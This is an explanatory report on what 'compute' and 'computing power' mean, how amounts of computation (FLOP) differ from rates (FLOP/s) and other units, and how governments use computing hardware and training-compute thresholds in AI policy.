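# "Compute", "computing power" and "compute governance": what the terms mean, why they are confused, and what follows for law

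## What do "compute" and "computing power" mean?

"Compute", as a noun, means the resources that a computer program needs to run. Engineers, journalists and lawmakers also use it to mean the machines that supply those resources, the speed of those machines, and the amount of calculation that a task has used. "Computing power" and "computational power" have much the same meanings. The word "compute" comes up most often in artificial intelligence (AI), where computing is one of the largest costs and where some governments use it to regulate the technology, a practice called compute governance. A law that restricts "computing power" may apply to a chip, a building or a completed task, depending on which meaning its drafters intended.

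### What a program needs in order to run

A program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out. Each elementary step, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or checking which is larger, is called an operation. Memory holds the numbers the processor is working on, and storage keeps the program's data when the power is off. If the data are on another machine, the program needs a network connection to fetch them.

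These resources cannot substitute for one another. A program that gets too little processor time usually just runs slowly, but one that gets too little memory may crash. In an early essay, *Transformative AI and Compute*, the hardware researcher Lennart Heim reduces the computer to logic (which carries out operations), memory, and the interconnect that moves data between them. Improving only one of the three does not make the machine better at its job. Heim notes that in modern computers the logic can often process more data than the interconnect supplies, so part of the logic sits idle. The question of how much compute a program needs therefore has no single answer, because it depends on which resource is short.

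Processors and memory both come as chips, small pieces of semiconductor that carry electronic circuits. An ordinary computer relies on a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip. AI relies mostly on more specialised chips, above all the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, notes that an AI chip in a data centre is usually of no use by itself. It needs a host server with CPUs, memory, storage and an operating system, so vendors often sell GPUs already built into racks.

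A cluster is a set of many chips, networked so that they can work as one system. Clusters are housed in data centres, and most people who use one rent it through cloud computing rather than own it. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which became the US government's reference text on the subject, describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, such as storage, processing, memory and network bandwidth. Customers take what they need and release it afterwards, the provider meters their use, and customers generally do not know exactly where the machines are. They can therefore use computing resources without possessing the machines, which matters for any rule that depends on how much compute somebody "has".

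### What training and running a model add

An AI model is a program too, but most of what it does depends on numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. Training means finding good values for these numbers by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters. Inference happens after training, when a user enters a question or an image and the model works out a response.

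Both use the same ingredients as any other program, but in very different proportions. Training performs a huge number of operations in a limited period, usually on a single large cluster. The part that needs the most compute is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from broad data. Fine-tuning and other adjustments come later and have traditionally needed far less. Heim writes that people who speak of the compute used for training usually mean only the final training run, which produces the finished model, although developers also make many trial runs first.

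The trial runs can be expensive. AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?* estimates that the final run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $50 million, and that training probably cost more than $100 million in total, including trial and error. If those estimates are roughly right, at least half the money was spent outside the final run, the one most people count. The split could be different if measured in computing operations instead of money.

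A single inference costs little compared with training, but a popular model performs a great many. Pistillo and colleagues' *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article about rules that apply once a training run passes a certain size, says that for widely used systems the total spent on inference can exceed the total spent on training by several orders of magnitude. Evidence on actual spending is limited. AI Now Institute could offer only one cloud provider's estimate, taken from an OECD report, that its business customers put 3 to 4.5 per cent of their infrastructure spending into training and 4 to 4.5 per cent into inference. That estimate does not cover the developers of the largest models, and AI Now adds that companies increasingly treat inference costs as secret.

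Inference has also become less uniform, because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this technique inference-time scaling. The phrase "inference compute" may mean the operations used for one response or for all responses together, so it needs to be defined each time it appears. Pistillo and colleagues use it only for one response, while a company planning its data centres would more naturally mean the total.

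### From reckoning to resource

The noun "compute" comes from the Latin *computus*, a calculation, and entered English about a century before the verb, according to the etymological entry *computer / compute* (2025) on the site Wordorigins. At first it referred to a treatise on calculating the church's feast days. The poet John Lydgate wrote in 1413 of the man who made "this compute, and the kalendre". Later the noun meant any reckoning. In 1705 a Bishop Wilson put some expenses at a hundred pounds "by a modest compute", and Samuel Johnson wrote in 1776 of delight "past compute". By the twentieth century it survived mainly in the set phrase "beyond compute". Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Compute* (1913) defines the noun as "Computation", marks it as rare, and cites the seventeenth-century writer Sir Thomas Browne.

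In all of these uses, a "compute" is either a calculation a person does or the resulting figure, so nobody could own it, rent it or run short of it.

The modern noun came in with cloud computing. When AWS (2006), Amazon's cloud business, announced Elastic Compute Cloud, it explained that the new service enabled "compute" in the cloud just as its older Simple Storage Service enabled storage there. The quotation marks are Amazon's. The same announcement uses "compute capacity" without them, so the word was apparently accepted as a modifier before it was accepted as a noun. In a retrospective post two decades later, AWS still offers "resizable compute capacity" and describes the service as its foundational compute layer. The noun was still optional in 2011, when Mell and Grance defined cloud computing without it, writing "computing resources" wherever a present-day author would probably write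 "compute".

Amazon's comparison also separated compute from storage, because a customer who buys them as two products will assume that compute does not include storage. General dictionaries have since defined the word more broadly. Dictionary.com defines the noun *compute* as the processing, memory and storage resources that a computer, network or program requires. Neither usage is wrong, but a contract for "all compute costs" would include storage costs only under the broader one.

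AI then gave "compute" a slightly different meaning. Heim's essay starts from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that tracked the compute used in the final training runs of well-known AI systems. In that post, compute is the amount of computation already used to train a model, rather than capacity that a cloud customer rents and returns. That amount can still be calculated years after the machines have been scrapped.

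Merriam-Webster's *compute* (2025) defines the noun as "the computational power or resources necessary for a computer or computer program to function". The entry is in the dictionary's slang section, though it calls the word more jargon than slang. It also notes a rare older sense, meaning calculation, and says the newer sense has spread over the last decade, especially in connection with cloud computing and AI. The definition is not limited to AI, so a payroll system and a computer game of solitaire also need compute in this sense.

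The examples under the definition are more specific than it is, and each uses the word in a slightly different sense. In the first, a source tells the *Financial Times* that OpenAI is struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT, which could mean machines or time on somebody else's machines. In the second, the economist Servaas Storm takes the word to mean millions of GPUs, enough data centres and enough cheap electricity. The third, from a neuroscience journal, is about the burden that a larger neural network places on the researchers' "compute capability".

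An encyclopedia may well give these meanings in the opposite order, defining compute first as the computing power or resources needed to train large language models (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) and then, by extension, as what any program needs. This is a defensible account of where most readers will come across the word, but the definition leaves out a good deal. It has no obvious place for inference, and it covers models that forecast the weather or predict how proteins fold only through the extension. It also reverses the order in which the meanings developed, since cloud companies were selling compute to online shops long before anyone trained a large language model. A rule that used the encyclopedia's first sentence as its definition would be limited to training, whereas Merriam-Webster's definition would extend it to every computer in the country.

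A columnist at MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, calls "compute" a scourge and asks what an executive means by saying that a company has "more compute". The columnist lists possible meanings, including chips, energy, capital expenditure, cloud access and time, and would prefer "computing power", "servers" or "computers". "Servers" would certainly be clearer, but "computing power" would not.

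### How researchers have sorted the meanings

Pistillo and colleagues call "compute" an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context. They apply it to infrastructure, meaning the hardware that developers need to build and deploy an AI system. They also apply it to the amount of "computational power" that one or more chips have used on a task such as training a model, measured in operations. They distinguish both from a chip's performance, which is how quickly it can carry out operations.

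Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of large technology companies, find three meanings where Pistillo and colleagues find two. Vipra and Myers West, in *Computational Power and AI*, are frank that they are describing their own habits as well as other people's. Sometimes "compute" means the number of computations a task needs. Sometimes it means hardware alone, like chips. Often it means what they call a stack, in which they list five layers:

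- chips such as GPUs;
- software that makes it possible to use such specialised chips;
- programming languages that suit machine learning;
- software for managing data;
- data-centre infrastructure that lets thousands of chips work together, including cabling, servers and cooling equipment.

The hardware and stack senses of "compute" differ in practice. A government that buys ten thousand GPUs has compute in the hardware sense as soon as they are delivered. In the stack sense it has one layer of five, and it will have compute only once it also has a building, cooling, cables and the software that lets programmers use the chips. The difference matters to Vipra and Myers West because they are writing about market power, and a company can dominate through software or data centres as well as through chips. AI Now Institute's topic page *Compute* gives a much shorter definition that returns to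 two senses, the number of calculations a task needs and the resources for carrying them out. Those resources include processing power, software, memory and infrastructure, so chips on their own are no longer a separate meaning.

Gupta and Ranjan (2024), in *A Primer on Compute*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, begin by saying that the term has no widely agreed definition. They then give it three meanings (a metric, hardware, and a stack) under nearly the same headings as Vipra and Myers West. But their metric is a rate, the number of operations that a processor can do in one second, while the corresponding item in Vipra and Myers West is a total, the number of operations that a task needs, however long it takes.

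Definitions that treat compute as a physical thing differ in what they include. University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a press notice for a report on regulating AI through hardware, lists only chips and data centres. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, adds electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments and researchers use as a common reference, includes software but doesn't mention electricity. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined compute as what it takes to "train and run" AI systems, which the 2026 edition changed to "develop and deploy". The change may only reflect an editor's preference, but the 2026 glossary counts collecting and cleaning data as a stage of development, so a server that only filters web pages is part of compute under the new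 wording and arguably wasn't under the old.

The texts that give these physical definitions also use "compute" to mean an amount of calculation. The 2026 safety report defines compute as hardware, software and infrastructure, but the same glossary says that floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) often serve as a measure of the compute used in training. Those operations measure calculation, not physical resources such as data centres. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines compute as chips, data centres and electricity, then almost immediately reports that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months, which refers to amounts of calculation. USCC avoids this inconsistency by leaving the word out of its glossary, though it describes AI training as "compute-intensive" and frontier models as the ones trained with the most compute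 available.

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* defines compute as any manipulation of information, or any type of calculation, whether or not it involves arithmetic. This makes compute an activity, close to the word's old sense of reckoning. The definition covers mechanical computers, quantum computers and the human brain as well as digital computers, but Heim considers only digital computing in the essay. He then treats compute as a quantity, defining the compute a task has used as the number of basic operations the computer has done. For most of the essay, he uses "compute used" more narrowly to mean the operations in the final training run of an AI system.

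This approach is attractive because everything follows from one idea, which stays valid as chips change. It is also the only one of these accounts to say explicitly that compute is a quantity while computational power is a rate. Still, Heim himself suggests that governments might regulate "access to compute", and nobody can have access to a count of operations. Governments can only control access to machines, or to time on them. The word's meaning shifts towards hardware as soon as the subject turns to policy, even in an essay that has just defined it differently.

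"Computing power" is no clearer than "compute", because it is also used in different senses. In Heim's remark about rates, computational power is how fast a machine computes. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a total, an amount that a training run uses. Vipra and Myers West open with the words "Computational power, or compute", which makes the two terms synonyms and therefore equally ambiguous. Replacing "compute" with "computing power" in a statute would give the reader a more familiar phrase but no more information.

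### The senses used from here on

Pistillo and colleagues' scheme is probably the most useful of these for reading laws, because it separates the amount of work done from the speed of doing it, and a regulator can measure both. Its weakness is that it puts a crate of chips, a working cluster, and a company's or country's ability to get computing done into a single category, infrastructure. Vipra and Myers West recognize more of these differences but use one noun for all of them. Using separate names is simpler, and the table below gives five names. Each example sentence is true only if "compute" has the meaning on its left.

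"Training compute" and "inference compute" are both amounts of computation. This report uses "compute" by itself as the general term when the difference does not matter or when discussing the word itself.

| Term | What it means | A sentence that needs this sense | Why the other senses fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | What a program needs in order to run: processor time, memory, storage, network | "The compute this website needs is two gigabytes of memory and an hour of processor time a day." | Memory is not a count of operations, and an hour of processor time is not a machine. |
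| Computing hardware | The physical machines: chips, memory, networking and the buildings that house them | "The compute arrived on four lorries." | Speeds and totals do not travel by road. |
| Processing speed | The number of operations a chip or cluster can carry out per second | "The new chip has twice the compute of the old one, so it finishes the same job in half the time." | It is still one chip, and the same job takes the same number of operations. |
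| Amount of computation | The number of operations carried out for a task | "Training the model took the same compute on the slow cluster as on the fast one; it just took months longer." | The machines, their speed and the hours all differ. Only the count of operations is the same. |
| Computing capacity | What a cluster, company or country could compute with the hardware available to it | "The university doubled its compute by renting time on a company's cluster, before it had bought a chip or run a program." | The university owns no new machine, no chip has become faster, and nobody has carried out an operation yet. |

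## How does an amount of computation differ from a rate?

An amount of computation is a total and a processing speed is a rate, but people use almost the same abbreviation for both. The total is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The rate is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

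In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues compare the number of operations used on a task to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance corresponds to the car's speed. The odometer records the same hundred kilometres whether the trip took one hour or five, so its reading cannot be used to work out the car's speed. The car's top speed likewise cannot be used to work out how far it has been driven.

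### "FLOPs" and "FLOPS"

Computer engineers commonly write "FLOPs", with a small s, for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS", with a capital S, for operations per second. The two sound the same and look the same in all-caps headings.

Many writers don't follow the convention. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the amount of compute used in training "in FLOPS". The chipmaker NVIDIA lists the speeds of two versions of its H100 chip in "teraFLOPS" for one and sometimes in "teraFLOPs" for the other. Readers can't tell from the prefix (tera for 10¹², peta for 10¹⁵, exa for 10¹⁸) whether an amount or a rate is meant, because the same prefixes are used for both. Our World in Data uses the petaFLOP as an amount, while NVIDIA (2022) advertised "one exaFLOP" of compute, meaning 10¹⁸ operations per second. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the chart and workings from Amodei and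 Hernandez's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, uses "PF" for a chip's speed on one line of a calculation and for the total number of operations on the next.

Some of the confusion is grammatical, because the s in FLOPS can mark a plural or stand for "per second". PETSc, a software library for scientific computing, prints counts of operations under the label FLOPS. When a user asked about this in 2017, the developer Barry Smith explained that nobody says "this calculation took 500 FLOP". Van de Wiel (2017) still recommended FLOP and FLOP/s, in *FLOPS vs FLOPS/sec from PETSc -log_summary*. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same proposal for writing about AI. One reply points out that the abbreviations for metres and volts take no s either.

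Another reply quotes a chat message in which the mix-up led to a wrong conclusion. Its writer had read that the human brain uses about 10¹⁶ "flops" and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ "flops". The writer inferred that GPT-3 had used ten million times more compute than the brain, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. But the first figure is almost certainly a rate and the second a total. Compared properly, the training run took as many operations as the brain would get through in ten million seconds, a little under four months. (Estimates for the brain vary by several orders of magnitude, so the four months are only illustrative.)

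Even a clearly labelled total depends on what counts as one operation. A lecture slide on Netlib, a repository of numerical software, counts a division as four flops and a logarithm as eight, whereas Our World in Data counts a division as one. These differences hardly affect totals for AI, because most of the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Those totals depend much more on whether that pair counts as one operation or two. Chips often perform the pair as a single instruction, and some measuring tools record it as one FLOP. Our World in Data counts it as two, to match the way manufacturers state chip speeds. A developer and a regulator who follow different conventions could therefore report totals for the same training run that differ by a factor of two.

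### From a speed to an amount

To turn a speed into an amount, one needs to know how long the machine ran and how hard it worked. For a training run the relation is:

> amount of computation = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use these factors in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The European Union's guidance for developers relies on multiplying much the same factors. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast a chip runs when all its relevant circuits are busy. Chips run slower than this in real training, largely because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

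*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives enough figures to check the arithmetic. Pre-training took about 235,000 hours, or 846 million seconds, of chip time on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. Nvidia puts the A100's peak at 312 trillion operations per second, and the run averaged about 21 per cent of that. Multiplying the seconds by the peak rate and by 21 per cent gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, the total in the report.

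The share of peak is usually the hardest factor for an outsider to know. In the EngGPT2 run it reached 31 per cent at best, and in another stage of training it averaged about 8 per cent. Amodei and Hernandez generally assumed a third when they had no better information. The assumed share can change the estimate considerably. *Thomson* (2026), another model report, calculates that the chips used for its larger model could have performed 7.1 × 10²³ operations at full speed, and estimates that they actually performed 4.6 × 10²³. Assuming 30 per cent would have given less than half that estimate. The developers took their shares from measurements on a smaller model, so their estimate is also partly an extrapolation.

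One can also count operations from the model's design and the data it processed, without considering the hardware. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Counting gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and chip time gave about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI found that the two methods often agree quite well but warns that the chip-time method can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

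A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has a peak speed of roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 H100s and closely related chips that xAI built in Memphis. At 40 per cent of its peak, the 100,000-chip cluster would carry out 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

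A cluster a tenth of the size, also running at 40 per cent, needs 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to do the same amount of computation.

US rules on AI have used both numbers as thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP for an amount and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a rate, and the two thresholds cover different people. A rule for clusters with a peak of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s covers the larger cluster from the day its owner switches it on, but never covers the smaller one. A rule for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP covers both developers, the one with the larger cluster after a month and the other after nine and a half months. It does not cover an owner who uses the larger cluster only to answer chatbot queries, or to train a new small model every week.

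Few companies would want to wait 289 days for a model while their competitors released newer ones, so a cluster half the size of the larger one is a more realistic example. It also stays under the speed limit, and it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that one of OpenAI's training runs lasted between 90 and 165 days.

A single letter can have an even larger effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the amount and FLOPS for the speed. It cites 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run as figures typical of regulatory proposals. If a drafter drops the S from 10²⁰ FLOPS, the limit becomes an amount of computation that the 100,000-chip cluster performs in two and a half seconds. If the drafter adds an S to 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit applies to nobody, because even the largest AI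 data centre that Epoch AI knows of would have to be more than 3,000 times as fast to reach it.

### Why one chip has several peak speeds

The figure of 100,000 chips holds only for 16-bit numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, or binary digits. More bits allow greater precision or a wider range of values. Many scientific simulations use 64 bits. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres assumes that the largest training runs usually use 8-bit numbers.

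Developers accept the loss of precision because shorter numbers take up less storage and can be processed faster. On the H100, according to NVIDIA, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the storage needed and doubles the number of operations per second. The same chip therefore has a peak speed for each format, and a buyer who asks how fast it is needs to specify the format.

The 16-bit and 8-bit speeds in NVIDIA's tables for the H100 include a further doubling from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some of the work when the numbers in a model follow a pattern that includes many zeros. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. Epoch AI halves the advertised figures because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs don't use the feature.

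| Number format | Advertised peak of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | Peak without sparsity | H100s needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 67 | about 1.5 million |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | about 990 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | about 51,000 |

If a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s doesn't specify a number format, the number of chips needed to reach it therefore depends on how the regulator counts operations. It would take about 100,000 H100s if the regulator counts 16-bit operations, about half as many if it counts 8-bit ones, and about 25,000 if it uses the advertised 8-bit figure, which assumes sparsity. NVIDIA's "one exaFLOP" was also an 8-bit figure with sparsity, for 256 chips. The same chips would manage about a quarter of that speed in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. US export controls deal with the problem by weighting a chip's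 speed by the bit length of the numbers.

Totals are usually not weighted by bit length. Our World in Data counts a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one each. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore finish the same number of operations in about half the time, if the hardware runs at the same share of its peak speed, while the reported training compute stays the same.

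A rule that mentioned only floating-point operations would, read literally, leave out work done on whole numbers. The H100 handles 8-bit whole numbers as fast as 8-bit floating-point ones, but operations on whole numbers are not floating-point operations, and NVIDIA gives their speed in TOPS. Pistillo and colleagues write "OP or FLOP" to cover both.

### Other units and what they leave out

AI researchers sometimes report amounts in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the figure given in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) rounds this to 10²⁰ and compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to get an amount. The unit is less common than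 it was, but the chemistry paper *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still uses it to report training compute. Its figures come from a formula based on model size and data, not on measured running time, so the "day" in the unit does not describe how long any machine ran. A figure of 1,000 petaflop/s-days gives the total number of operations, but not the machine's speed or running time.

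Chip-hours are closer to what companies record, and cloud providers already use them to bill customers, as Pistillo and colleagues note. They are also simple to calculate. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. But the unit doesn't account for the chip's speed or how much of that speed the program achieved, and both can vary enormously. The larger Thomson model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, little more than a third of what EngGPT2's pre-training needed on A100s, yet by the developers' estimates Thomson used about eight times as much computation.

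The H100-equivalent is a common unit for comparing the computing capacity of different AI chips. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit speeds, without sparsity, of all the AI chips at a site and divides by the speed of one H100. The result measures computing capacity as a rate, although "a million H100-equivalents" sounds like a count of objects. Because it uses data-sheet speeds, it leaves out memory and the network between the chips. It also does not show that the chips form one cluster, because Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre, whether or not they are networked together.

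Money can measure an amount of computation when somebody rents chips, or a capacity when somebody buys them. Epoch AI takes about $2 as the going cloud price for an hour on one H100, within a range of $1.50 to $3. The 29-day run needs 69 million chip-hours, so renting for it would cost around $140 million. Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, which suggests that buying a cluster half that size would cost about $3.5 billion. The price of computation has also fallen steeply over the years, so a fixed limit in dollars allows more computation each year.

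The next table gives both versions of the worked example in all these units. The purchase price and electricity figures are simply scaled down from those for Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues say required about 300 megawatts.

| Unit | 100,000 H100s for 29 days | 10,000 H100s for 289 days |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Petaflop/s-days | 1.16 million | 1.16 million |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 69 million |
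| Rental cost at $2 an hour | $140 million | $140 million |
| Electricity used, at full draw | 104,000 megawatt-hours | 104,000 megawatt-hours |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $3.5 billion | $350 million |
| Electrical power | 150 megawatts | 15 megawatts |

### Electrical power as a measure of computing capacity

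Companies and journalists increasingly describe data centres in megawatts or gigawatts. This gives "power" a second meaning, since a "powerful" data centre may calculate quickly or need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI uses the word both ways. One of its charts lists the record-holding sites by its estimate of their "computing power", in H100-equivalents, and another ranks sites by "power capacity", in megawatts.

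Electricity is a practical stand-in because outsiders can see signs of it. Operators rarely publish how many chips they have, but cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, and permits often list backup generators. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from this works out how much electricity the computers can draw. It then infers the type of chip from what the owner is likely to have bought, and divides to get the number of chips. It calculates processing speed last. Sometimes it already knows the chips and can run the calculation the other way, which it considers more reliable.

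Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the AI company Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, a newer site from the builders of Colossus, was second with about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824. A later version of the data ranks Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top sites is uncertain in both versions.

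New Carlisle has about a quarter more electrical capacity than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents to Abilene's 1,019,000. The likely reason is that Amazon equips its sites with its own Trainium chips, and different chips do different amounts of calculation per watt. A legal limit set in megawatts would therefore probably rank the two sites in the opposite order from one set in FLOP/s.

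The relation between power and computing capacity also changes over time as chips become more efficient. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a nine- to tenfold increase. Over the same two years, the fleet's capacity in H100-equivalents grew about seventeenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the gigawatt figures alone understate the growth in capacity.

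The megawatts in Epoch AI's ranking measure IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, so the 99 sites in its data have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power but 20.4 gigawatts in total. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The figure in "one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore cover the computing hardware alone or include cooling and other overheads, and in either case the equipment counted will usually draw less than a gigawatt.

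## What is compute governance?

Compute governance means using computing resources, or measurements of them, to pursue AI policy goals. A government practises it when it bans exports of AI chips, gives university researchers time on a public cluster, or makes companies report their largest training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, describes compute as a lever for governments that want, for example, to limit misuse, support domestic industries or compete with other countries. These goals can conflict, so two governments may both practise compute governance while working against each other.

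Their article summarises a much longer report by nineteen researchers, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Later papers often cite the report for the basic argument. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, and the article says it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

### Why computing hardware is easier to govern than data or talent

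Compute matters because developers have fairly reliably made models more capable by training them with more of it. The amount used for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to monitor and restrict than any of these, because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in a large building that needs permits, cooling and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are being used for.

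Compute is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also can't do another's. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent has no similar measure, and the nearest are figures such as citation counts.

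Compute also comes from a concentrated supply chain. When the report appeared, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. NVIDIA had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect supply almost everywhere. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentration makes such control practical is getting shorter.

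### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could strengthen a government's ability to see what AI developers are doing (visibility), influence who gets computing resources and for what (allocation), and prevent or punish rule violations (enforcement). They describe a dozen mechanisms as illustrations and say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

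One mechanism for visibility is an international register of AI chips. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check for missing chips. Regulators would then know roughly how much hardware each company or country had, but not what it was being used for.

For allocation, the report describes a "compute reserve". A government, or a group of them, would buy most or all of the cutting-edge chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them at a pace it chose. If the reserve's managers decided that AI was advancing too quickly, they might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. The report acknowledges that a reserve would probably make chips more expensive and could give its managers too much power, and that stored chips would lose value.

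Manufacturers could build an enforcement mechanism into chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could design chips that communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and only slowly with any chip outside it. The owner could run smaller jobs normally but could not join many groups into a cluster large enough for a frontier model. Heim and colleagues noted that no such chips existed when they wrote, and the right speed for the slow link is still a research question.

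All three mechanisms act on hardware, and none of them requires anybody to count the operations in a training run.

### How other definitions differ

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has published two shorter accounts. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, from 2024, defines compute governance as setting rules on computing resources "to achieve governance", which leaves the purpose open. It gives only two reasons why compute governance is attractive, which are that compute is detectable and quantifiable. It omits excludability, although the same page suggests that cloud companies could act as enforcers, and it is hard to see how they could do so without being able to cut customers off.

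ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* defines compute governance more fully, as the rules and policies for "overseeing access to and use of advanced computing resources". Its examples include monitoring who has the most capable hardware, setting thresholds for large training runs, and sharing computing resources more widely. It also mentions registries of high-risk AI systems, which list software products rather than machines.

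Two introductory pages give narrower definitions. EA Forum's *Compute governance* describes a field concerned with controlling and governing access to computational resources, and AISafety.info's *What is compute governance* limits the subject to access to the hardware needed to develop and run AI. Ansari's 2026 paper also begins with controlling access to computational resources, but it defines compute as the processing power used to train models. Its first example is the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which determines which developers have extra duties but does not control access to computational resources.

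### Three practices with the same name

The definitions disagree partly because they cover different practices. Some measures regulate computing resources, meaning chips, data centres or cloud access. Others supply those resources through subsidies or public clusters. A third kind regulates AI models and uses computation only as a measure, so that a developer has certain duties if it trained a model with more than a given number of operations.

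Rules that use compute only as a measuring stick fit the name "compute governance" least well. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, but "user governance" would be a poor name for it, because the number only identifies the largest platforms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses that law as a parallel for thresholds based on training compute. If a legislature replaced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a sum of money, a developer above the threshold would still have to notify the government, test the model and protect it from theft.

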